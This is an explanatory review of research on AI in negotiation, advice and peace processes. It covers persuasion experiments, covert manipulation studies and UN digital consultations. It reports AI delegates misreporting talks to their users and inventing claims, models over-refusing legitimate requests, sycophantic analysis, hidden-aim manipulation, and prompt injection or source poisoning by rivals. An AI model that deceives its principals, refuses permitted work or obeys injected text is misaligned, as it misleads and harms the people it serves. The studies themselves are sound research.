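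An agent that refuses every request would keep its principal's secrets but be useless, so Li and Shi also tested whether models would carry out their own principal's reasonable requests, such as summarising the principal's notes. One of the two researchers works for a company that sells negotiating agents. Nine of 13 models failed in at most about 20 per cent of cases overall. Three failed in more than half, almost always because they refused legitimate requests. Instructions and extra training reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. Liu found a similar pattern when he gave Li and Shi's loyalty instructions to one of his models. Breaches fell, but so did the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, from 59 to 26 per cent.

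A delegate also has to be honest with its own principal. Pan and colleagues found that agents misreported the negotiation to their users in about 13 per cent of runs, with rates ranging from 1.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent urged its user to accept a deal, claiming that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Another told its user that it would make a counteroffer, but accepted the other side's proposal and blamed "the system". Misreporting earned the agents nothing extra, so better results do not show that a delegate is honest.

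Agents with a user also presented flexible wishes as fixed demands in 17 per cent of runs, compared with 3 per cent for agents without a user. One user described a goal as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Between rival governments, this could end talks that both wanted to continue. The exact rates are uncertain because another language model checked the runs, and real officials may behave differently from simulated users.

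None of this directly measures whether delegates flatter their principals, but research cited by Pan and colleagues gives grounds for concern. It found that assistants tend to agree with users at the expense of the truth, and do so more when they can see their past conversations. A delegate that had worked with the same minister for months might therefore become less likely to report that a cherished demand was hopeless. The minister could guard against this by having somebody else read the full record of the talks. Developers also see agents invent things. In Anthropic's market, an agent arranging an outing with a dog said it had been busy moving into a new home.

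### Training and preparation

Universities use AI to prepare people who will do the negotiating themselves, which avoids the problem of mandates. Samuel Dinnar told the Harvard programme's summit about three kinds of bot that he and his colleagues built for two MIT courses in spring 2024. One helped students prepare for a six-party role-play, and another helped them reflect on it afterwards. The third played the people at home whom a negotiator has to satisfy (Putnam's second table). Dinnar's evidence was students' learning steps and their reactions to the coaching. These are largely self-reports, so they don't establish that the students reached better deals.

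There is stronger evidence for ACE, a system that coaches people in negotiation. Its developers collected transcripts of negotiations between business students and worked with experts to classify the mistakes in them. ACE negotiates with a user, looks for these mistakes and explains how to correct them. In an experiment where people negotiated twice in quick succession, those who received ACE's feedback improved significantly more than those who received no feedback or another kind. However, the developers were testing their own system, and the experiment was too short to show whether the improvement lasts.

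Another project at the summit used AI simulations to measure negotiating skill. Scores improved significantly over a three-day course, but the AI was used to assess the students, so the improvement is evidence about the course rather than the AI.

The second-table bot may be the most useful of these ideas for diplomats. A negotiator who practises explaining a concession to a sceptical legislature might discover early that the legislature will reject it. But the bot would need to raise the actual legislators' objections, and the bland statements that models wrote for countries in trade disputes suggest that a general-purpose model might not.

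### Do weaker parties catch up?

Cheap AI advice could give small delegations the kind of preparation that only rich governments can now afford. Developers hope to help individuals in a similar way. JusticeTech, a project at Ohio State University, is building tools for people who face eviction cases without a lawyer. But if wealthy parties get better AI, their advantage could grow.

Anthropic's market provides the clearest evidence that stronger AI agents get better deals. In two of the market's four versions, the company randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. People with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus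 results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. A government would examine its deals more closely, but it would rarely learn the worst terms its rival would accept, so it might not notice a disadvantage either.

The same study offers some support for the opposite view. If an owner's bargaining style makes little difference to the agent's results, a timid person with a good model may do about as well as a tough negotiator. Delegation could then reduce the advantage of skilled hagglers and increase the advantage of whoever has the best model. *Project Swap* also found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

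In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues mention a "Skill Amplifier" pattern, in which the benefits of AI went mostly to high-performing players. That would widen the gaps between players even if everyone had the same system, but a passing remark is weak evidence. In their experiment, people who trusted AI more beforehand also used it more, so equal access need not lead to equal use. ACE improved performance on average, but that average doesn't show whether weak negotiators gained more than strong ones.

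*Not My Truce* (2026) notes that few studies have examined whether personality predicts who benefits from which kind of help. A better test would measure people's skill first, give AI help to a random half and check whether the gap between strong and weak negotiators narrowed. Harang Ju of MIT presented a similar design at the Harvard summit, with random assignment to different styles of AI coaching, but he had only hypotheses at that stage and no results. Current evidence supports the claim that unequal models widen gaps better than it supports the claim that shared models close them.

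Even if an AI adviser closed the gap in negotiating skill between two rivals, differences in power would remain. In the first example from Fearon's model, war would give A 0.5 of the territory on average after its costs, and B would concede up to 0.7 to avoid fighting. A good adviser might help B concede only 0.5 instead of 0.7, which is a large gain. It could not get B a better deal unless it also found B an ally or some other way to make war less attractive to A.

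## Experiments on overreliance and persuasion

A good adviser can help B only if B's officials know when to follow its advice. They may accept bad advice, which is *overreliance*, or reject good advice, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. Someone may also have built the adviser to steer their decisions.

### Telling overuse from underuse

To tell whether people trust an AI system too much, researchers need to know what people would have answered without its advice and whether the advice was correct. Counting how often people follow the advice isn't enough, because they should follow it when it is right. Suppose a ministry's analysts answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a rival will accept a clause on inspections, first on their own and again after seeing an AI system's answers. The system is right on 80 questions.

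| | System right (80 questions) | System wrong (20 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts right before the advice | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Analysts right after the advice | 65 | 4 | 69 |

Although the total rose from 60 to 69, which might satisfy the ministry, the analysts used the system poorly. They overused it when it was wrong, giving up six of their ten correct answers, and underused it when it was right, correcting only 15 of their 30 wrong answers. Copying the system every time would have raised their score to 80, but they would have lost all ten answers on which they knew better, and one of those might have decided the treaty.

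### Cadets, officers and machine advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a national security experiment that predates today's language models. The researchers tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

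People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. The differences are modest, and relatively few people scored near the top of the scale. The measure also counts switches to right and wrong answers together, so it shows how willing people were to defer but not whether they deferred too much.

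Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated the two by comparing cadets with civilians. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9 per cent of cases and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. In cases where the AI was wrong, the figures were about 18 per cent for civilians and 8 per cent for cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI.

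Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain this, but the experiment can't establish it because the two groups differed in other ways. The civilians lived in nine countries and took part three years earlier. They also identified only 52 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 77 per cent for the cadets. That is barely better than guessing, so they had less to lose by taking advice. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this difference in skill, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of it.

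Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases, much more often than they followed bad advice. That figure is probably too high. The researchers say they counted only cases where the AI contradicted the participant. Because the advice was random, this should have happened in about half of the roughly 520 easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, but the analysis includes 516 cases. It therefore seems to count many cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed.

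The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in training. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets couldn't check the claim about testing, and a dishonest supplier could make the same claim.

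Officers can also be wary of machines. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a close copy of a real AI targeting system, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Comparing the two sources also can't rule out that people rely too much on both. For example, if only 40 per cent of each source's recommendations deserved approval, people who approved 70 per cent of the human ones and 60 per cent of the AI's would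 be approving too many from each.

In an Australian experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference to trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them whether to shoot. Some films carried labels that imitated the output of AI software, and some of those labels were wrong. The researchers think the trainees relied on what they saw for themselves, though an experiment with 81 people could have missed a small effect.

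Senior officers' stated attitudes are more relevant to diplomacy but are weaker evidence of behaviour. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI in strategic decisions. They trusted it more for non-lethal purposes, with a degree of human control and under international oversight. Officers may not act on these attitudes when a system gives them an answer during a crisis.

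None of these experiments had officers consult a current language model, and the task matters a great deal. The Australian trainees could check a label against what they saw on the screen, but a diplomat can't observe a rival's reservation value. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models explain their advice fluently, which makes it seem more credible, and that they use the same tone on every subject, including those the user can't check. Earlier research on automation also found that people are more likely to skip checks when they are overloaded, as a delegation is on the last night of talks.

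An aid's good record can make overreliance worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A delegation that had received good advice from an AI system for months might therefore be checking it least closely when it made a serious mistake.

Flattery can distort an adviser's analysis, just as it causes problems in delegates. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports that models shifted their analysis as well as their stated conclusions towards what users expected, and that more capable models did this more. A minister who hopes that a rival is bluffing could receive an analysis that supports this view and mistake it for independent confirmation.

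### Why AI persuades people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

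The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The human persuaders did less well.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online recruits chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

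The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

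In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. The sums were small, but the result shows that the AI's advantage extended beyond survey answers to real donations.

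The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from how much information they can produce. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted an AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the debaters, who had by then had eight hours of coaching. The restriction cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

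The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies they still made fewer than five. Yet they were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made about 12. The researchers also did not assign the number of claims at random, so persuaders who made many claims may have differed in other ways.

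Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. How strongly people felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. A long, detailed message from a rival's AI can therefore seem well informed to delegates whether or not it is.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. In a negotiation, an effect that lasts a few weeks may be enough to get a signature. But a delegation that gave way under many arguments might no longer believe them when its legislature votes months later, and the other side would then have a signed treaty that nobody in that country was willing to defend.

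The experiments are weaker evidence of how experienced diplomats would respond, because the people being persuaded were paid volunteers talking to strangers about policies they had no power over. Diplomats have instructions to follow and colleagues to consult, and they expect the other side to try to persuade them. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7 points).

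### Advisers with a hidden aim

Participants who argued with Hackenburg and colleagues' AI could see that it had taken a side. An adviser that seems neutral may be harder to resist. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines *AI manipulation* as covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an aim that the person can't see.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. The others consulted one of five leading language models, whose instructions varied by group.

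| What participants used | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| AI that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| AI told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| AI told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time, so the order of the books made little difference. The AI's descriptions of the books had a large effect. Only 22 per cent of the people whose AI promoted books noticed any bias, and this fell to 15 per cent when the AI tried to hide its aim. Hiding it made the AI less effective, but people still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as they did with the search page.

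*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) describes a trial in which 233 people consulted one of three AI agents about financial decisions and emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. One agent was neutral, one had a hidden aim, and one had both a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics. Agents with hidden aims steered people towards harmful choices even without instructions about which tactics to use.

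Officials often choose between packages of similar value, as readers choose between novels they might equally enjoy, and small biases in an adviser's recommendation are hard to see in such choices. A treaty matters more than a free book, so a minister would probably notice if an adviser recommended a terrible one. In the first example from Fearon's model, though, A's adviser could recommend settling for 0.52 when 0.65 was available, and the deal would still pass every check against A's reservation value of 0.5. A would lose 0.13 of the territory with no obvious sign that something was wrong.

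### How a rival could bend the advice

A hostile supplier would have much the same control over the adviser as the researchers had in the bookshop experiment. It could train the adviser or write its instructions so that it favoured one outcome, and users would see only helpful conversation. A ministry that depends on a few suppliers may have little choice about whom to trust. The supplier could also keep the adviser unbiased on routine questions and bias it only on rare, important ones, which would hardly change an average score like the one in the analysts' table.

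A rival could also distort an AI adviser's answers without altering the model, by planting false information in its sources. If the adviser uses retrieval-augmented generation, a false report in its document collection can affect every answer that draws on that report. The official reading the answer sees a fluent summary, perhaps with a reference to the report, and may assume that somebody has checked it.

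Rivals can also use their letters and drafts to manipulate the other side's AI. If officials read an AI summary instead of a 90-page proposal, the people who write the proposal will start to write for the summariser. They could bury a concession that they want the other side to miss, or include text that the model treats as an instruction, a trick that worked in the MIT competition. A careful ministry would have its AI analyse everything from the other side but never treat any of it as a command, and would have a person read every clause in full before accepting it.

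### Testing the remedies

The most common proposal is to show people the evidence behind the advice. In the Israeli experiments, more detail removed the difference between trust in the AI and trust in human officers, and the researchers report that it led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. More detail therefore counters underuse, but it is less clear whether it also reduces overuse, because accepting more advice helps only if the advice is good. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Listing sources also does little good if people don't open them.

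In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues predicted that warning people about the bias and clearly labelling books "Sponsored" would protect them, but the fall from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent was not statistically significant. Readers may not have minded that a book was sponsored, whereas a diplomat would certainly mind if a rival had sponsored a clause. Even so, the result gives little reason to rely on a notice that an adviser may be biased.

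General statements of uncertainty haven't worked reliably either. In the aircraft task, the 702 young civilians changed their answers almost equally often whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested or still in training (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The cadets did take the description into account, so training may help people use such information. A probability for each forecast would give officials more information than a general description, provided the ministry checked past probabilities against actual outcomes.

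Asking people to decide before they see the advice may reduce overuse, but there is little evidence for this here. Everyone in the two aircraft experiments decided first, and some still gave up correct answers, so the method doesn't fully prevent it. The experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether deciding first helped. It might also make people cling to their first answer and so increase underuse. It would still be worth doing, because a ministry that records its analysts' first answers can calculate both overuse and underuse.

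Consulting several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each get 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will agree on a wrong answer once in 1,000 questions. But if all three rely on the same planted report, they will all be wrong whenever the answer depends on it. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences in how well five models promoted books, so switching models would not have protected readers from whoever wrote the instructions. The ministry would need different suppliers, separate instructions and, as far as possible, different sources.

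Agreement between AI models is weaker evidence when the models come from the same company. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used three models to decide which of 1,339 reported AI incidents involved overreliance, and required all three to agree. Two of them came from OpenAI and might well make the same mistakes.

None of these experiments assigned someone to argue against the machine, but Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that it would be hard. Their debaters spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only one point, which could easily be chance. An official who makes five claims in reply to the machine's 37 will probably seem to have the weaker case even when the machine is wrong.

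The ministry could make the contest fairer by limiting the AI to a short brief and giving the objector time to check each claim. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such a limit can remove an AI's advantage over a skilled human, though it doesn't make the AI's claims more accurate. The objector could also use a second AI system to prepare the opposing case. That system should not be told which answer the minister prefers, since models tend to shift their answers towards what their users expect.

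A ministry can test whether safeguards against bad advice work on its own staff by planting such advice in a rehearsal. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment the ministry could copy. Participants saw 28 messages from an assistant, ten of them scripted manipulations, and the researchers counted how often people chose the option the assistant favoured. They compared four kinds of live warning with no warning. The ministry would also need a group with a neutral adviser, because officials will sometimes choose the favoured option on its merits. If officials chose it seven times in ten with the biased adviser and four times in ten with the neutral one, the bias would have changed three decisions in ten. The ministry could then repeat the exercise with shorter briefs, a second supplier or an official objector, and keep whichever reduced that number without making staff reject good advice.

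## AI in working diplomacy and peace processes

Mediators and governments use AI in real disputes, but they rarely compare results with and without it. Most public accounts come from the organisations that ran the projects or sell the tools. The best-documented use is a modest one, asking large numbers of civilians what they want from peace talks.

### A conversation with a thousand people

In June 2020 the office of Martin Griffiths, then the UN envoy for Yemen, held an online discussion with more than 500 Yemenis at once about a ceasefire, the peace process and humanitarian relief. It lasted three hours over two days. The office used a kind of AI system that no active UN mediation had used before, according to its own account, *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*. In January 2021 Stephanie Williams, the acting envoy for Libya, held a similar discussion with 1,000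 Libyans. The UN's partner was Remesh, an American start-up.

Nobody can read a thousand answers in a few minutes, and no participant can vote on all of them, so the software has to estimate most of the votes. Bilich, Masood and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Peace via Inclusivity*, describe a cycle that takes minutes:

1. The moderator sends an open question.
2. Participants write answers, then vote on a small sample of each other's. Sometimes they say whether they agree with an answer, and sometimes they choose between two.
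3. The software predicts the missing votes and estimates what share of the group agrees with each answer.
4. The moderator reads the results and decides what to ask next.

The third step rests on a simple formula:

*Chance that person i agrees with answer j = σ(m + b)*

Here *m* is how much this person likes this answer, *b* is how readily they agree with things in general, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The software looks for values of *m* that fit the votes it has, assuming that a few underlying patterns of opinion explain most of those votes. If two people voted the same way on eight answers, and one also agreed with a ninth that the other never saw, the software will predict that the other would probably agree with it too.

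Bilich and colleagues tried this on about 110 crowdworkers, with questions about topics such as their hobbies. The average question drew 136 answers and 1,537 votes for or against them, about a tenth of the almost 15,000 votes possible. Participants also made a similar number of choices between pairs of answers. With about 15 votes per person, the model correctly predicted 70 to 80 per cent of the votes withheld from it. It also estimated the share of people who agreed with an answer, with a typical error that it calculated to be 1.5 percentage points.

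That margin covers only the people in the conversation. Even a random sample of 110 people from a country would add a typical sampling error of up to 5 points, and people who can get online during a war are not a random sample. Three of the four researchers worked for Remesh and the fourth for the UN. They calculated that ending one major conflict a week sooner could save 230 lives, but this is the average weekly death toll of a war, and the trial gave no evidence that the system would shorten one.

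The same predictions can show where divided groups agree. If participants state their region or party, the software can estimate support within each group and apply the kind of bridging-based ranking Konya and colleagues used with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The joint phase of that work also ran on Remesh, whose chief executive is Konya, so the encouraging result came from the software's supplier. The predictions are likely to be weakest for small factions, because the model has few similar voters to learn from.

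### Who was left out, and who listened

Muna Luqman, who founded a Yemeni aid organisation, took part in the 2020 conversation. She liked the anonymity and thought the participants were representative, but the questions changed so fast that she couldn't answer most of the open ones. Ahmed Baider, a journalist in Sana'a, had to keep refreshing the page because his internet was slow. Bilich and colleagues found that their fast method significantly overstated its confidence when it had fewer than two votes per person. The system would therefore have had to estimate the most about the people with the worst connections. About a third of the participants were women, according to *AI & Peacemaking*, and Griffiths acknowledged limits in "reach and representation".

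In Libya, roughly half of those who signed on were still writing answers at the end of conversations of up to 90 minutes, according to a press report carried by Chitral News. Remesh can adjust the results so that factions count about equally. If 800 participants supported one side and 200 the other, each of the 200 would count four times as much. This corrects the balance between the sides, but it doesn't make those 200 people representative of their side. Anonymity encourages people to speak honestly but makes it harder to notice if an armed group has sent its supporters. Bilich and colleagues mention malicious participants as a risk and recommend a system for validating who takes part.

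The evidence that these conversations influenced negotiations is thin. According to *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021), an announcement by the UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL), 76 per cent of participants wanted national elections on 24 December 2021, and every participant supported the October 2020 ceasefire. Unanimity among 1,000 people in a divided country suggests that opponents of the ceasefire stayed away, or that the summary was loosely worded. Williams promised to use the answers to inform all the UN's talks, but the elections did not take place that December.

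Enterprise, a news service, went further and wrote that Libyans' answers were taken to the ceasefire negotiations and presented as public opinion. That can't be true of the January conversation, because the parties had signed the ceasefire almost three months earlier. An earlier conversation may have been used this way, but nothing in the announcement supports that.

Libya's more recent Structured Dialogue had a clearer way of getting the public's views to its participants, about 120 Libyans who drew up non-binding recommendations. UNSMIL organised virtual dialogues and surveys that reached 10,451 people, and fed online discussions with more than 3,200 young Libyans into the four working tracks. All of this could have been done without AI, so the scale of a consultation is not evidence that AI made it possible.

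More than 6,500 people took part in Sudan's Tagadom process through platforms including Pol.is and Mersal, according to a talk by Allan Cheboi of Build Up, a peacebuilding organisation. The process was named after a coalition of civilian groups. On Pol.is, people vote on each other's short statements, and the software groups those who vote alike. It can then pick out statements that have support in every group, without anyone having to declare a party or region. The University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker*, a write-up of the event by one of its hosts, says the platforms let citizens "co-create dialogue outcomes", but it doesn't identify any outcome that the platforms changed. Neither of the two forces fighting the war belonged to the coalition, so even adopting every popular statement would not have bound the people who could stop the fighting.

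### Turning voice messages into themes

Kufus (2026), in *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen*, gives a much fuller account of a later project run by CMI, a Finnish peace organisation he advises. CMI had already helped senior politicians from Yemen's main parties write a shared vision of the country as a federal democratic republic by 2040. Between January and March 2025, it asked 150 young people what they thought of this vision.

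A chatbot on WhatsApp asked each participant ten open questions, which they could answer whenever they had a connection. About 60 per cent of the answers were voice messages. Software transcribed them and translated them into English, and a program called Talk to the City extracted 1,742 arguments and sorted them by meaning into seven themes and 17 subtopics. Each argument linked to the participant's own words so CMI's staff could check it.

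Unlike Remesh's method, grouping arguments by meaning does not measure support for them. The program found 247 arguments about the economy, which shows how many different points people raised but not how many people would back any one policy. To find common ground, the organisers would still have to put the arguments to a vote or ask everyone about them directly.

Grouping can also make people appear to agree when they don't. The program sometimes confused "federalism" with "decentralisation", and staff had to correct it. A federal constitution usually protects regional powers, whereas a central government can often take back powers it has decentralised. A mediator who treated the two as the same might report a consensus on the question that divides Yemen's north and south.

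Kufus reports that 77 per cent of participants viewed the vision favourably and 8.7 per cent mainly negatively. This is weak evidence of public support, because the parties whose leaders had written the vision also nominated the participants. He acknowledges that the nominations favoured young people with political connections over independent activists, and that the need for digital skills and an internet connection excluded rural people.

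The disagreements are probably more useful to a mediator. Participants split almost evenly on whether reconciliation is possible before a political settlement, whether foreign involvement helps, and whether democratic institutions or basic stability should come first. This report gave the parties a list of subjects they still had to discuss, whereas the Habermas Machine would have searched for a statement most people could endorse.

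CMI shared the results with the participants and the party representatives, and intended the results to inform a policy roadmap. CMI (2025) calls them "actionable intelligence for mediators and policymakers". Delivering the results to politicians is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the politicians acted on them.

Such answers are also hard to keep confidential. CMI stored no names and restricted access to the raw data, but the chatbot recorded each person's age, gender, location and party. The 150 participants came from 17 governorates and seven political groupings, which gives 119 possible combinations even before counting age or gender. A party official who remembered his nominees could probably identify some of them from these details alone. The data also passed through WhatsApp, the messaging company Twilio and a Google database, so a Finnish organisation's consultation in Yemen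 depended on three American suppliers. Kufus attributes the 94 per cent completion rate largely to trust in CMI and warns that other organisations may not be trusted as much.

### What Putin's envoy said

Mediators can also use AI to analyse what the parties say. According to Conciliation Resources' *AI and future mediation*, the UN's Innovation Cell has experimented with extracting positions and common ground from long negotiating texts. But *Supporting peace negotiations in the Yemen war through machine learning* (2022) noted that researchers had not yet tested some promising argument-analysis methods on first-hand records of peace talks, which are usually secret.

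Negotiators have a similar use for AI when they prepare their own side. Kirill Dmitriev, a special envoy of President Putin, praised it for this at a conference in Moscow on 27 November 2026. He said a user can describe a possible diplomatic agreement, get feedback from the system, and then ask how the agreement could "better reflect Russia's stance", according to the English version in TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*.

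Reports differ on whether Kirill Dmitriev was describing his own use of AI. The Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Putin’s representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* presents his remarks as an admission that he uses AI to work on the settlement with Ukraine. Other Ukrainian outlets reported much the same. The Romanian outlet Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* notes that he spoke in general terms and did not say whether he had used AI in the peace talks.

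The quotation favours the Romanian reading. In the Russian text that 72news.ru (2026) took from TASS, Dmitriev says *mozhno*, an impersonal word meaning "one can". He doesn't say "I" or mention Ukraine. He may well use such tools, but the quotation doesn't show that he does.

Dmitriev also warned against relying on AI alone. According to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*, he said that results always need checking and that leaving everything to AI would be "very dangerous for the world". The drafting matters because he is one of the Kremlin's main channels to the American negotiators. According to Gândul, he reportedly worked on the American 28-point peace plan of 2025, and Reuters traced the plan to a document written by Russians.

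Asking an AI for the draft that best reflects one side's position, as Dmitriev suggested, is a poor way to find a deal. In the inspections example, that draft gives A all 100 of its points and B nothing, so B would refuse it. CSIS made a similar request when it asked for a draft closer to Ukraine's interests. If both governments prepare this way, each may arrive with better arguments for a draft that the other can't accept. Asking for trades across issues would be more useful.

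Dmitriev stressed that Russia could use its own models. This makes sense for confidentiality, because an envoy who types his minimum terms into a foreign company's system discloses them to that company and perhaps to its government. A domestic model reduces this risk, but it may also repeat the government's account of the war, which would make it less useful for working out what the enemy will accept.

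### What practitioners want and fear

The humanitarian negotiators who worked with Ma and colleagues wanted AI to help them explore options rather than give them instructions, and they were surprisingly tolerant of occasional errors and biases. That tolerance is reasonable for people who already check information with colleagues, but it would be risky for a delegation with no time to check.

Negotiators similarly told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, for *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024), that they saw a use for tools that remove a specific obstacle, such as poor access to information. Akord.ai, a chatbot from the charity Conflict Dynamics International, was built for young Sudanese who want to contribute to peacebuilding but know little about past negotiations. It draws on 1,500 documents about Sudan, which its makers have published, so critics can see where its answers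 come from.

The chatbot is also supposed to help people develop "governance options", which worries its critics more. Its recommendations reflect the charity's preferred approach of compromise and power-sharing. Jonas Horner, who has worked on Sudanese peace negotiations, told the Bureau that groups "fighting their way to the table" to win a share of power helped cause the war. If he is right, a chatbot that learns from past agreements may recommend the arrangement that gave armed groups a reason to fight. Tarig Hilal of Akord.ai answered that nobody should depend entirely on the tool, and the company told the Bureau that it wants more data and feedback from Sudanese users.

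Project Didi, an Israeli start-up, tries to judge when a deal might be acceptable rather than what it should contain. It looks for shifts in public feeling in Israeli and Palestinian news. According to the theory behind it, both sides have to become less confident of victory at about the same time, and both have to see a way out. But at the time of the Bureau's report the Palestinian model was not in use, so the tool could not show whether both sides were ready. This was partly because language models work better in Hebrew than in Arabic and the company had gathered less Palestinian news.

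The Bureau also looked into CulturePulse, a company whose co-founder claimed 95 per cent accuracy in "managing future outcomes by predicting human behaviour". Nobody can interpret that figure without knowing what the company predicted. If a ceasefire holds on 95 days out of 100, a program that always predicts it will hold is 95 per cent accurate, even though it misses every breach. Wired had reported that the United Nations Development Programme hired the company to model Israeli and Palestinian society. The agency confirmed a contract worth $113,000, which ended in December 2023, but denied using CulturePulse's technology and said the war had stopped the analysis. The Bureau found no record of the project on the agency's transparency website, and CulturePulse did not answer its questions.

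Claims about monitoring should be easier to test. At the event where Cheboi spoke, the chief executive of Hala Systems said that AI had supported ceasefire monitoring in Yemen and Ukraine by combining satellite images with other data. Inspectors could visit a sample of the places where such a system reported a breach, and some where it didn't, and count its mistakes. Rivals who fear the other side will cheat would have a strong interest in those figures.

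### What outsiders can check

Published research offers little help in judging the AI tools that governments use. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records, nearly all of them papers, published between 2018 and April 2026. They found only 12 that evaluate AI for statecraft, by which they mean how a government or similar body deals with the outside world. Seven of the 12 test AI on games such as Diplomacy and Civilization.

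They first searched titles and abstracts for terms about AI, evaluation and foreign affairs. They then used language models to help classify the 1,370 most promising records, and checked by hand those that seemed to qualify. To test the search, they examined 500 of the records it would have excluded and found none that belonged in the final group.

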